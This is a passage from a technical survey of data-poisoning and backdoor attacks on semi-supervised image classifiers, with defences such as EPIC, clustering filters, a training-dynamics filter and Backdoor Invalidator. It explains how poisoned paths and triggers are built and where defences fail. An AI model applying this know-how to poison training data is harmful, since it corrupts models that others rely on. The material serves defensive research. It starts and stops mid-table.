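Suppose a class has five clean examples with gradients of 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and one poisoned example with a gradient of 3.0. With two medoids, EPIC first chooses a value from the middle of the clean group and then 3.0, which is far from everything else. The other clean examples all join the first medoid, so 3.0 is alone in its cluster and EPIC removes it. If the attacker adds a second poisoned example at 3.1, one of the two becomes a medoid and the other joins it, so EPIC keeps both.

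The following results are for CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned. Each cell gives the value without a defence, then with EPIC.

| Attack | Training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | From scratch | 45% / 1% | 95.0% / 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent, a backdoor | From scratch | 78.5% / 11.6% | 94.4% / 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% / 1% | 94.7% / 94.8% |
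| Feature Collision | Last layer only | 40% / 0% | 94.7% / 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% / 0% | 92.2% / 92.4% |

EPIC reduced the success rate of every attack, though the backdoor still worked more than a tenth of the time. It lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points when training from scratch but didn't lower it when starting from a pretrained network. Builders who start from a foundation model are closer to the pretrained case. Accuracy probably fell for the same reason the value 2.0 was lost in the small example, since an unusual clean image can also have an isolated gradient.

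Yang and colleagues also compared EPIC with filters that use embeddings, in shorter training runs of 40 passes against Gradient Matching.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 minutes |
| Deep *k*-NN | 21% | 91.9% | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 40 minutes |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 31 minutes |
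| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 minutes |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 1.0% | 87.0% | 17 minutes |

Deep *k*-NN, which removes examples whose labels differ from those of their neighbours in embedding space, barely reduced the attack success rate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, which look for poison that stands out in the embeddings, did somewhat better. The adversarial poisoning defence adds its own poison during training so that the network learns to resist it. It matched EPIC with an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 90.7%, but took about two hours. EPIC is fast partly because it stops training on the examples it removes.

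Using more medoids makes the filter stricter. In runs of 200 passes, increasing medoids from 10% to 30% reduced the attack success rate from 2.3% to 0.7% but lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 87.1%. Therefore, 10% seems the better starting point unless the attacker can make larger changes to the images. When Yang and colleagues doubled the permitted change per pixel, Gradient Matching's success rate was 90% without a defence, 10% with 10% medoids and 0% with 20% medoids.

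These attacks were not designed to evade EPIC. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they mostly tested it on poisoned datasets that others had published. They describe how an adaptive attack might work but don't test one. The attacker would have to create effective poisoned examples with similar gradients, much as poisoned examples with similar embeddings defeat a low-density filter. This would be harder than crowding the embeddings together, because the gradients would have to stay similar throughout training. Yang and colleagues argue that crafting such examples would take too much computing and might weaken the attack. They think it more worthwhile to study whether an attacker could choose starting images whose gradients end up close together.

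EPIC also needs a label for every example, so on an unlabelled pool it would have to rely on pseudo-labels. With cross-entropy, the gradient almost vanishes when the model is confident, as it is on the light copy of every image that FixMatch accepts. Anyone trying EPIC with FixMatch should therefore compute gradients on the heavy copies, and average over several of them because random alterations could make a clean image look isolated. Leaving a flagged image out only until the next check would also be safer than deleting it permanently, since its pseudo-label, and therefore its gradient, may change.

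## Poison that forms a path between two classes

An attacker who can only add unlabelled images has to get the model to produce the wrong label itself. In 2021, Carlini showed that a closely spaced series of images can do this. The series starts at a correctly labelled example of the attacker's chosen class and ends at the image the attacker wants the model to misclassify. During training, the pseudo-label spreads from each image to the next until it reaches the last one.

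### How the label travels

Suppose the target is a photograph of a truck and the attacker wants the model to classify it as a deer. The first image in the series is a copy of a labelled deer photograph, the last is the truck photograph, and the ones in between change gradually from the deer into the truck. In the simplest version, they are blends of the two pictures.

The label spreads along the series as it does through any cluster, except that here the attacker has chosen where it goes. Once the model is confident that one image is a deer, it trains on that image as a deer, which raises its confidence that the next one is too.

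The model will probably give a single planted image near the boundary between the two classes the label of its true class, and the boundary will stay where it was. The series works because it fills a narrow strip of the gap between the two clusters. Attackers had already used such "bridge" examples against clustering programs to make them merge two separate groups.

Carlini checked this explanation by saving FixMatch's predictions after every epoch, which is one pass over the training data. At first the model gave every image on the path a probability of about 10% for the attacker's class, as expected with ten classes. After ten epochs it recognised the labelled end. It then assigned the attacker's class to the other images in order along the path, reaching the target at about epoch 80. In some failed attacks the label spread only partway before the pseudo-labels stopped changing, and he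 couldn't explain why.

*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a similar delay for attacks that use interpolated images, which lie between two other images. The attacks' success rate rose gradually in supervised training, but in semi-supervised training it stayed low and then climbed rapidly. A classifier that looks safe halfway through training may therefore be unsafe by the end.

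### Why the path does not look isolated

In the earlier example of eleven clean values, an attacker could fill the gap between the two groups by adding a value every 0.2, from 0.5 to 4.9. With *k* = 2, every poisoned value is then 0.2 from its second-nearest neighbour, and every clean value is 0.1 or 0.2 from its own, the same range as in the two clean groups before the attack. A low-density filter with a cut-off of 0.5 therefore removes nothing, and neither does a high-density filter with a floor of 0.05. Even the rare clean value now has a typical distance, because poisoned values lie close to it.

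Increasing *k* can expose an isolated clump of poison but not a path, because the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbor never jumps along a path. In the middle of this path, that distance is 0.4 for *k* = 4, 0.6 for *k* = 6 and 0.8 for *k* = 8, and both ends of the path run into clean data.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, which may help the defender detect a path. Doubling *k* doubles the distance to the *k*th nearest neighbor along a line, but increases it by only about 7% in an evenly filled ten-dimensional region. A path could therefore appear as a string of examples with unusually low local intrinsic dimensionality, which dimensionality-aware outlier detection estimates. Carlini did not test such a filter, and consecutive video frames would probably show the same pattern.

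Filters for wrong pseudo-labels are also likely to miss the poisoned images on the path. Each image passes the confidence threshold because the model has just trained on an almost identical one. A vote among neighbours would usually confirm the image's label, since its nearest neighbours are other images on the path with the same label.

A person might notice the blended pictures, in which a deer and a truck show through each other. Rejecting clearly wrong images is much easier than labelling them. It may take a doctor to say what a medical scan shows, but anyone can reject a picture that isn't a scan. Another version of the attack, though, used a generative model to produce the in-between images so that they would look less suspicious. This version succeeded in nine of ten attempts with 1% of the pool poisoned.

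### How often the attack worked

Carlini tested the attack on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 with seven semi-supervised methods. Most experiments used the three most accurate: FixMatch, MixMatch, and UDA (unsupervised data augmentation), which is closely related to the other two. Each cell below gives the number of successes in eight attempts, which used different random pairs of images. An attempt succeeded only if the classifier gave the target the label the attacker had chosen. CIFAR-10 and SVHN had 40 labeled images each, and STL-10 had 1,000.

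| Dataset and method | 0.1% poison | 0.2% poison | 0.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, UDA | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SVHN, UDA | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| STL-10, MixMatch | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| STL-10, FixMatch | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Overall, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when 0.1% of the data was poisoned (50 images on CIFAR-10) and 91% of the time when 0.5% was poisoned. The poisoned models kept their normal accuracy on other images.

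With only eight attempts, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%, and five successes with anything from 24% to 91%. MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and 0.1% poison appears in two of the paper's experiments, with four successes in one and six in the other. The attempts also reuse the same random images within each experiment. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it means the 64 attempts behind each overall rate cover fewer than 64 separate image pairs. The number of attempts is small because training takes so long. One FixMatch run took 20 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10.

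This attacker knows at least one example in the labelled set. Keeping that set secret helps, but does not prevent the attack. An attacker with no knowledge of the training data still succeeded in 24 of 48 attempts with 1% poison. The target ended up with a wrong label in all 48, though often not the one the attacker wanted.

Starting from a pretrained model made the attack easier. Carlini trained a model on half of the unlabelled pool, gave the attacker its weights, and then continued training on the other half with 0.1% poison added. Eight of ten attempts succeeded. Attackers can also get the weights of a public foundation model, so builders who start from one may face a similar risk, though Carlini did not test a foundation model.

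### Accuracy and vulnerability

The more accurate methods were also more vulnerable. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% poison, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, MixMatch and UDA. It rarely succeeded against the four older methods, which were at best about 60% accurate, and it never succeeded against one of them, Mean Teacher.

More accurate methods are more vulnerable to this attack, likely because they become accurate by spreading a few labels a long way through the unlabelled data, and the attack relies on the same ability. Carlini suspects that better methods extract more meaning from that data. He concludes that progress in semi-supervised learning is unlikely to prevent such attacks and may make them worse.

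The older methods differ from the newer ones in more than accuracy, so he also weakened the three newer methods until their accuracy was only 70 to 80%. The attack again succeeded more often against more accurate models. But he weakened the methods by using a slightly smaller network and fewer training steps, and a label that takes 80 epochs to reach the target may not get there in a shorter run. In another of his experiments, with a quarter of the usual training on half of the pool, the attack's success rate against FixMatch fell to 51%. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of training length. He also acknowledges that he may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit recent methods, though he thinks this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

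Backdoor attacks provide some evidence for the link. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that their backdoor usually worked less well when the model was less accurate on the attacker's chosen class, and they relate this to Carlini's result. The pattern is less regular across methods. On STL-10, MixMatch had the lowest clean accuracy of five methods (86.7%) but an attack success rate of 86.2%, while FlexMatch had a clean accuracy of 88.1% and an attack success rate of only 49.8%. The comparison is unfair because the attack on MixMatch used a stronger trigger and MixMatch had more labels.

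Additional labels make a classifier more accurate, and they also tended to make it safer from poisoning. The next table shows how many of eight attacks succeeded with 0.1% poison, for different numbers of labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40 labels | 250 | 4,000 | SVHN, 40 labels | 250 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

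Carlini attributes the improvement to the model having to guess less when it has more labels. Nearly all of the improvement comes from MixMatch and UDA on CIFAR-10, where the number of successful attacks fell from 10 out of 16 to 3. FixMatch was as vulnerable with 4,000 labels as with 40, so people who use it can't count on more labels for protection. Switching to an older method would sacrifice far too much accuracy to be a sensible defence.

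### Some images are easier targets

The attack's success varied widely between images. Carlini paired 40 starting images with 40 targets and trained a separate FixMatch model for each of the 1,600 pairs, using the shortened training that gave the 51% success rate. The attack made images pass for birds or cats in 85% of cases, but for horses in only 25%. Some targets almost never took the wrong label and others nearly always did, and success also depended on the starting image. Despite several attempts, Carlini could not explain the differences between individual images.

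A possible explanation comes from supervised learning. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes with Gradient Matching, which alters a few correctly labelled training images. They tried to make the classifier assign each plane to each of the nine other classes, and ran the attack eight times for each of the 900 combinations of plane and class. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded every time, and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

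They then looked for a way to predict the difference without carrying out an attack. Their simplest measure comes from training a model many times on clean data:

share correct = (number of epochs, over all runs, in which the image gets its true label) / (total number of epochs).

Images with a low share were easy to poison, with an average success rate of 93.8%. For images with a high share, the average was as low as 47.3% for some of the attacker's chosen classes. An image whose label keeps changing during clean training probably lies close to a class boundary, so a small push is enough to move it across.

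This result is consistent with the link between accuracy and vulnerability, because Xu and colleagues compare different images under one training method, while Carlini compares different methods. It is unclear whether Xu and colleagues' measure also explains Carlini's hard and easy targets, since in his attack a label has to spread along a path that covers the whole distance between two images.

The measure could still be useful to a defender who knows which inputs matter most, such as the photographs of a few hundred people in an access system. The defender could rank these inputs by how stable their labels are and check the least stable ones separately. If the true labels are unknown, the defender can use the share of predictions that match the most frequent one instead of the share that are correct. However, the team trained 100 models for 40 epochs each to compute the measure on CIFAR-10,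 and the training data has to be clean, which nobody can guarantee for scraped data.

### Searching for straight lines and large clusters

General defences against poisoning are poorly suited to this attack. Fine-tuning the finished model on clean data might remove the poison's effect, but a developer with only 40 labels has too little clean data. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the model. According to Carlini, this protection weakens so quickly with each added example that it only works against attackers who insert fewer than three to five, whereas poisoning just 0.1% of CIFAR-10 means inserting 50. He therefore looked for filters that detect the path itself and flag a small number of images for removal or human review.

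His first filter detects plain blends. If every image on the path is a weighted average of the same two pictures, all of them lie on a straight line in pixel space, where each image is a list of its pixel values. For three images *u*, *v* and *w*, the point on the line through *u* and *w* that lies closest to *v* is

*u* + *t*(*w* − *u*), where *t* = (*v* − *u*)·(*w* − *u*) / |*w* − *u*|².

If *v* is a blend of the other two, its distance to this point is zero, apart from the rounding of pixel values. For example, if each image had two pixels, with *u* = (10, 200) and *w* = (110, 100), the image (60, 150) would lie halfway along the line between them, while (60, 180) would be about 21 units away from the line. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so three unrelated photographs have practically no chance of lying on one line.

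Carlini tried random combinations of images and found the poison in less than ten minutes on a graphics processor. That time is plausible for a pool of 50,000 images with 50 poisoned, because three images chosen at random all lie on the path about once in a billion tries, and each try takes very little computation. But the filter can't detect the version of the attack that uses generated images, because those don't lie on a straight line in pixel space.

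Agglomerative clustering starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the smallest distance between clusters exceeds a threshold. The filter then removes the largest cluster. This method does not assume that the path between the two classes is straight.

Suppose four clean photographs have the values 0, 4, 9 and 15, and the attacker adds a path from 4 to 9 in steps of 0.5, including a copy of each end. If clusters merge when their closest members are within a threshold of 1, the whole path and the clean photographs at 4 and 9 form one cluster. The photographs at 0 and 15 each stay alone. Removing the largest cluster deletes all the poison and two clean photographs.

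This filter worked against the attacks Carlini tested it on, because neighbouring images on a path are far more alike than two ordinary photographs. With 50 images on the path, each step covers on average about 2% of the distance between the deer and the truck. The filter in effect removes dense clusters however far they extend, so the length of the path doesn't protect the poison.

Removing the largest cluster has weaknesses. Like most cut-offs, it removes something even from a clean pool. If two attackers each plant a path, it removes only one of them. A large group of copies, such as the 798 birthday cakes that Huang and colleagues found, would also easily outnumber a path of 50. Merging duplicates first, then reviewing every unusually large cluster, would be safer.

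The more serious limitation is that both filters measure distance in pixels, which is a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing. Moving a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by the width of one stripe reverses almost every pixel, although a person would hardly see a difference. If the images on the path also differed by small shifts or changes of colour, they would no longer be close in pixel space and the clustering would miss them. The defender could switch to a measure that ignores such changes, but the attacker could then look for one it doesn't ignore. Carlini wanted to avoid this back and forth, so his last filter doesn't use distance between images.

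### The training-dynamics filter

The last filter uses changes in the model's predictions during training. The pseudo-label of a clean unlabelled image depends on many other images with roughly equal influence, while that of an image on the path depends almost entirely on a few others on the path. If one image influences another, a change in the prediction for the first should be followed by a similar change for the second.

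The filter works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the whole pool, including any poison. After each epoch *t*, record the model's class probabilities *f*ₜ(*u*) for every unlabelled image *u*.
2. Compute the change from each epoch to the next, Δₜ(*u*) = *f*ₜ₊₁(*u*) − *f*ₜ(*u*).
3. For each pair of images, compare the changes of *u* with the changes of *v* one epoch later:

   Influence(*u*, *v*) = Σ |Δₜ(*u*) − Δₜ₊₁(*v*)|² + |*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*)|²,

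   where the last term compares the prediction for *u* after the second-to-last epoch with the prediction for *v* after the last one.
4. For each image, find the five others with the lowest values and average those values.
5. Remove the images with very low averages and train a new classifier from scratch on the rest.

The score's name is a little confusing, because a low value means a strong influence. The number five is not critical, since Carlini got similar results with anything from two to ten.

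The following invented example tracks only the probability of "deer" over five epochs. A and B are neighbours on a path, with A closer to the labelled deer. C is a clean image of a deer.

| Image | Epoch 0 | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the path | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, next on the path | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C, clean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

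The changes are 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0 for A, and 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0 for B. A's first three changes each match B's change one epoch later, so Influence(A, B) is 0. The changes for C are 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. With the same one-epoch shift, the differences between A and C are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.2, and the sum of their squares is 0.30. All three images finish with the same label and confidence, so a filter that looked only at the finished model could not distinguish them.

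The order of the two images matters. Influence(B, A) is 0.48 because A's prediction has already changed by the time B's does. The target at the end of a path has no later image to influence, but it probably still gets a low score on a real path because neighbouring images there are so alike that their predictions change almost together.

In a typical FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and 0.2% poison, the clean images had an average score of about 0.02. Every poisoned image scored below 0.0002, and their mean was 0.00003. Carlini reports that the filter separated poisoned from clean data perfectly in every setting he tried, and he shows further runs of FixMatch and MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. These scores depend on the number of epochs and on how much the predictions fluctuate, so a builder would have to look for a similar gap in their own scores rather than reuse these values as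 a cut-off.

The filter still found all the poison when the attack had failed to change the target's label, but it also flagged 0.1% of the clean images. On CIFAR-10 that is about 50 images, so with 50 poisoned images in the pool, about half of those flagged would be clean. Removing these clean images had no measurable effect on accuracy, and a person could check all 100 flagged images in a few minutes.

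The clean images that came closest to being flagged were duplicates or near-duplicates of others in CIFAR-10. Two copies of a photograph influence each other strongly and their predictions change together, so they look like neighbours on a path. Removing them does little harm because another copy usually adds almost nothing. Merging copies before training should leave fewer images to review.

### What the filter costs and where it is untested

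The main drawback is a second training run, which adds another 20 hours on a graphics processor for FixMatch on CIFAR-10. The predictions must also be stored. A pool of 50,000 images with ten classes produces half a million numbers per epoch, which is easy to store, but 2.3 million images with a thousand classes would produce 2.3 billion. Comparing every pair of images in a pool that large over all epochs would take a lot of computation, so a builder would probably need an approximate search for the closest matches.

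The filter needs no labels beyond those the classifier already uses and, unlike DIFT, no clean reference images. It also doesn't depend on what the images on the path look like, as long as the label spreads from one to the next. It should therefore also work against paths of generated images, although Carlini gives no separate results for them.

He also does not report results for the attack on a pretrained model. The label has a shorter distance to spread in such a model, and fine-tuning often takes only a few epochs, so there would be fewer changes in its predictions to compare. Recording the predictions several times per epoch might help, but this is untested.

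The score measures similarity in timing, which does not establish that one image influences another, because both may be responding to a third. Carlini calls the measure a simplistic approximation and expects future attacks to defeat the filter. He did not build such an attack, so his results apply to attackers who did not try to evade it.

### Later attacks and replications

A literature search in October 2026 found no published attack designed to evade the training-dynamics filter. The filter may be hard to evade, but it is at least as likely that few people have tried. The search also found no replication of the path attack or the filter on newer methods such as FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch.

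The closest follow-up on images is a negative result by Shejwalkar and colleagues, who tried to plant a backdoor using paths from ordinary images of the target class to the same images with a trigger. The model gave all of the poisoned images the intended label, but the backdoor did not reach a high success rate. They suspect that the trigger was too faint in many of the images for the model to learn from it. They tested five defences against their main backdoor attack, but not Carlini's filter.

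*Semi-WTC* (2022) used Carlini's experimental settings with a network traffic classifier. The poison changed a counter in the packet headers, which served as a backdoor signal. With 1% of the data labelled, the classifier still had an accuracy of 93.1%. The paper takes this as a sign of robustness, but overall accuracy does not measure whether a backdoor worked.

Later defences for the unlabelled pool have mostly dealt with backdoors instead. Two examples are *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) and *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues describe their defence as one of the few known efforts to protect semi-supervised classifiers from such attacks.

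## Backdoor triggers in the unlabelled pool

Carlini's path attack has to carry a pseudo-label from one class into another. A backdoor attack can avoid this by using images that already belong to the target class. For example, an attacker who wants the model to classify every input containing the trigger as a deer adds the trigger, a faint pattern, to real photographs of deer and uploads them.

### Why the pseudo-label is correct

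The model learns what deer look like from the clean labelled set, so it correctly labels the planted photographs "deer". The photographs pass the confidence threshold, their neighbours have the same label, and a second annotator would agree with it, so a check for wrong labels would not detect them.

The backdoor forms when FixMatch trains on the heavily altered copies. The alterations may hide the antlers in one copy and the legs in another, but a trigger that survives them appears in every copy. No image of another class contains the trigger, so nothing in the training data contradicts the rule that it means "deer".

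How strongly the model learns this rule depends on how well it recognises the animal without the trigger. If the model gives a heavy copy a probability of 0.99 for deer from the animal alone, the size of the loss's slope is only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. At a probability of 0.40 it is 0.60, so the push towards "deer" is sixty times as strong, and the model can learn to associate the label with the trigger as well as with the visible parts of the animal. Planted images should therefore do most damage when the model has some difficulty recognising the animal.

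Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked the pseudo-labels of planted horse images during FixMatch training on CIFAR-10. The model labelled more and more of these images "horse" as training went on, and the attack success rate rose too, with some delay.

### How often the attack works

The assumed attacker knows the classes and the training method, but not the labelled images or the network's design. Older backdoor attacks nearly always fail under these conditions because the classifier doesn't reliably give the target label to images from other classes, and the patch blanked out in the strongly augmented copy often covers a small trigger.

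The table gives the attack success rate of the paper's own method. Poison made up 0.2% of the training data, except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.1%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | – |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
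| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | – |

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe twenty combinations of dataset and method but left out two on CIFAR-100 because training took too long. Attack success was above 80% in 14 of the other 18. On both CIFAR datasets, 0.2% of the training set is 100 images, which is 2% of the target class on CIFAR-10 but 20% on CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 training images.

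Checking a classifier's accuracy does not reveal the backdoor. Poisoning never lowered accuracy by as much as 1.5 points, and with FixMatch on CIFAR-10 the poisoned classifier was more accurate than the clean one, at 93.5% against 91.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the trigger gave the model an additional cue for learning the target class.

Among the amounts of poison tested, from 0.1% to 0.5%, the attack worked best in the middle of the range. With too few poisoned images, the model didn't learn the trigger, and with too many, some of the images received labels other than the target class.

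### When the pseudo-labels spread over several classes

Connor and Emanuele examined this second problem in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 1% poison. Before adding the trigger, they made the planted images harder to recognise, either with small calculated changes to the pixels or by blending in a picture of another class.

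Without such changes, the attack succeeded 73.7% of the time on average, compared with 32.9% in supervised training with correct labels. Moderate pixel changes raised the two averages to 93.6% and 82.6%. With strong changes, the attack on supervised training became even more effective, but the attack on FixMatch failed. Blending produced the same pattern.

The difference comes from where each method gets its labels. In supervised training, a planted deer image keeps the label "deer" even when it is barely recognisable, so the model has to rely on the trigger. FixMatch has to predict the label, and when the image is strongly changed, its predictions spread over many classes. The trigger then appears with many labels and predicts none of them, so the model learns to ignore it.

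With unchanged or lightly changed images, the model guesses nearly all the labels correctly, but it may not need the trigger to do so. The attack was often weak when the target class was automobiles or ships, and Connor and Emanuele suggest that the model can use these classes' distinctive features instead. The attack was most reliable when most planted images received the target label and a few were confusing. In those runs, the share labelled as the target class rose steadily, and then almost all the remaining planted images switched to it at once, including some the model had confidently put in another class. By then the model had apparently begun to use the trigger to guess their labels.

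These results suggest that filters that remove wrong pseudo-labels could either strengthen or weaken a backdoor. If the planted images' pseudo-labels are spread across many classes, removing the wrong ones leaves only the planted images that link the trigger to the target class, which could make a failing attack succeed. If just a few planted images have wrong labels, removing them probably weakens the backdoor. A builder can't tell which case applies without knowing which images are planted.

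Connor and Emanuele suggest removing images whose pseudo-labels change rapidly during training, though they did not test this. The filter would remove the confusing images that strengthen the backdoor, but it would miss planted images that had the target label from the start, and those alone can be enough to create the backdoor. It would probably also remove clean images near class boundaries, where the model already gets too little training.

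They also point out that activation clustering and spectral signatures need training labels, because both methods look for unusual groups within each class. Pseudo-labels could replace the training labels, since they are mostly correct for this kind of poison. But according to Wang and colleagues, the separate clusters that activation clustering relies on no longer appear in semi-supervised classifiers under attack. DIFT did find a tight cluster of poisoned images, but in contrastive encoders. Those encoders train without pseudo-labels, which may pull the planted deer images towards the other deer.

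### Five general defences

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five defences that don't depend on a particular training method:

- Fine-tuning continues training on clean labelled images, in the hope that the model forgets the trigger.
- Fine-pruning first deletes the units in the last convolutional layer that clean images don't activate, and then fine-tunes.
- Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model and trains the original to match the copy's internal activations.
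- Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) looks for training images whose loss falls unusually fast and then trains the model to get them wrong.
- STRIP checks inputs to the finished classifier. It disturbs each input heavily and flags it if the prediction hardly ever changes, as should happen when a trigger controls the prediction.

Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in per cent. STRIP is not in the table because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

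| Defence | CIFAR-10, FixMatch | CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | SVHN, FixMatch | SVHN, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 / 88.1 | 90.6 / 84.3 | 94.5 / 97.1 | 93.2 / 83.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.9 / 81.5 | 90.7 / 76.8 | 93.4 / 95.2 | 92.1 / 79.4 |
| Fine-pruning | 91.7 / 82.6 | 88.9 / 81.8 | 95.1 / 98.1 | 92.8 / 80.8 |
| NAD | 88.4 / 64.0 | 87.1 / 61.3 | 82.3 / 92.1 | 84.3 / 80.4 |
| ABL | 93.2 / 89.3 | 90.0 / 86.1 | 94.0 / 97.1 | 93.1 / 84.1 |

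None of the four defences came close to removing the backdoor. NAD did best on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points and gave very little protection. With FixMatch on SVHN, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time after fine-pruning had deleted 80% of the units. ABL failed because it looks for images whose loss falls early, and heavy alteration keeps the loss on planted images about as high as on clean ones. STRIP caught over 90% of the inputs with the trigger for FixMatch on SVHN, where the backdoor was strongest, but failed completely in the other three settings.

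Later tests of fine-tuning and NAD gave conflicting results. The table compares attack success rates for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 in three papers that used the same kind of trigger. The third row comes from *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues), which introduced the UPure defence.

| Test | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
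|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 88.1% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 64.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 93.8% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 59.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | 97.5% | 3.6% | 95.0% | 3.3% |

The amount of clean data does not seem to fully explain these results. Shejwalkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the classifier's own labelled set of 100 images. Lee and colleagues write that they gave these defences 5% of the labelled data as extra clean images, although their appendix describes the fine-tuning data as the classifier's own labelled set. Even 5% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set would be only 2,500 images, and Wang and colleagues had 4,000 labels and still got a poor result. The learning rate or the length of fine-tuning may matter more. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but these results are no guarantee that it will work.

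### Changing every image instead of removing some

A filter that removes poison has to find nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, 100 planted images are enough for this attack, so a filter that catches 90% of a batch of 1,000 would still leave enough behind. The alternative is to alter every image in the pool so that the trigger stops working, which doesn't require scoring the images, setting a cut-off or deciding which ones are poisoned.

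A filter with a 1% false alarm rate discards 1% of the clean images and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas neutralising the triggers removes some detail from every image, even when there is no attack. With neutralisation, the builder also never learns whether the pool contained poison or who supplied it.

### Backdoor Invalidator

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind, Backdoor Invalidator, in 2025 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026. The figures here are from the 2025 version. Backdoor Invalidator adds three steps to an existing method such as FixMatch.

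The defence applies a Gaussian blur to all training images, labelled and unlabelled. This replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its surroundings, with weights that shrink with distance. A simple one-dimensional version gives the pixel itself a weight of ½ and each neighbour ¼. A row of pixels that alternates between 100 and 130 then becomes 115 everywhere, which removes the pattern. An edge with values (100, 100, 200, 200) becomes (100, 125, 175, 200), so it is softer but still present.

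**Learning what an image is not.** In the first stage of training, the classifier does not learn from the pool that an image is a deer. It learns which classes the image does not belong to. For each class *j*, the method assigns the label "not *j*" with probability

(1 − *p*(*j*)) × σ,

where *p*(*j*) is the model's probability for class *j*, and σ is the share of the pool on which its guesses for the light and heavy copies agree. If σ is 0.5 and the model gives an image a probability of 0.70 for deer and 0.02 for truck, the image gets the label "not deer" with probability 0.15 and "not truck" with probability 0.49. Early in training σ is low, so the method assigns few labels.

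To train on these labels, the method converts the model's class probabilities into probabilities for the exclusions:

*P*(not *j*) = Σ *Q*(*i*, *j*) × *p*(*i*), summed over all classes *i* other than *j*.

*Q*(*i*, *j*) is a running estimate of how often an image of class *i* gets the label "not *j*". The loss compares the result with the assigned labels.

Wang and colleagues argue that a model can easily link a trigger to one class but has much more trouble using it to exclude all the others. This is plausible but incomplete, because excluding nine of ten classes amounts to choosing the tenth, so the model could still learn the link, only more slowly. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the best classifier for this loss is the same as for ordinary labels. The proof covers only accuracy on data like the training data, which never includes a truck with the trigger.

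**Mixing with clean labelled images.** In the second stage, the defence uses mixup to blend each confidently classified image from the pool, *x*ᵤ, with a labelled one, *x*ₗ:

*x* = λ*x*ₗ + (1 − λ)*x*ᵤ, with λ at least 0.5.

If λ is 0.7, blending a labelled horse with a planted deer produces an image labelled 70% horse and 30% deer, with the trigger still visible. Over many blends, the trigger appears with every class. This stage also resumes using the ordinary FixMatch loss.

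Wang and colleagues report that the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. They tested five attacks, but three succeeded at most 36% of the time without a defence, so the average must cover only the other two. One of those is the attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, and the other hides its trigger in the image's frequencies.

They also tested the steps separately against the attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, using FixMatch. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

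| Steps used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 / 93.8 | 71.1 / 91.8 |
| Blur | 92.6 / 8.9 | 59.4 / 11.2 |
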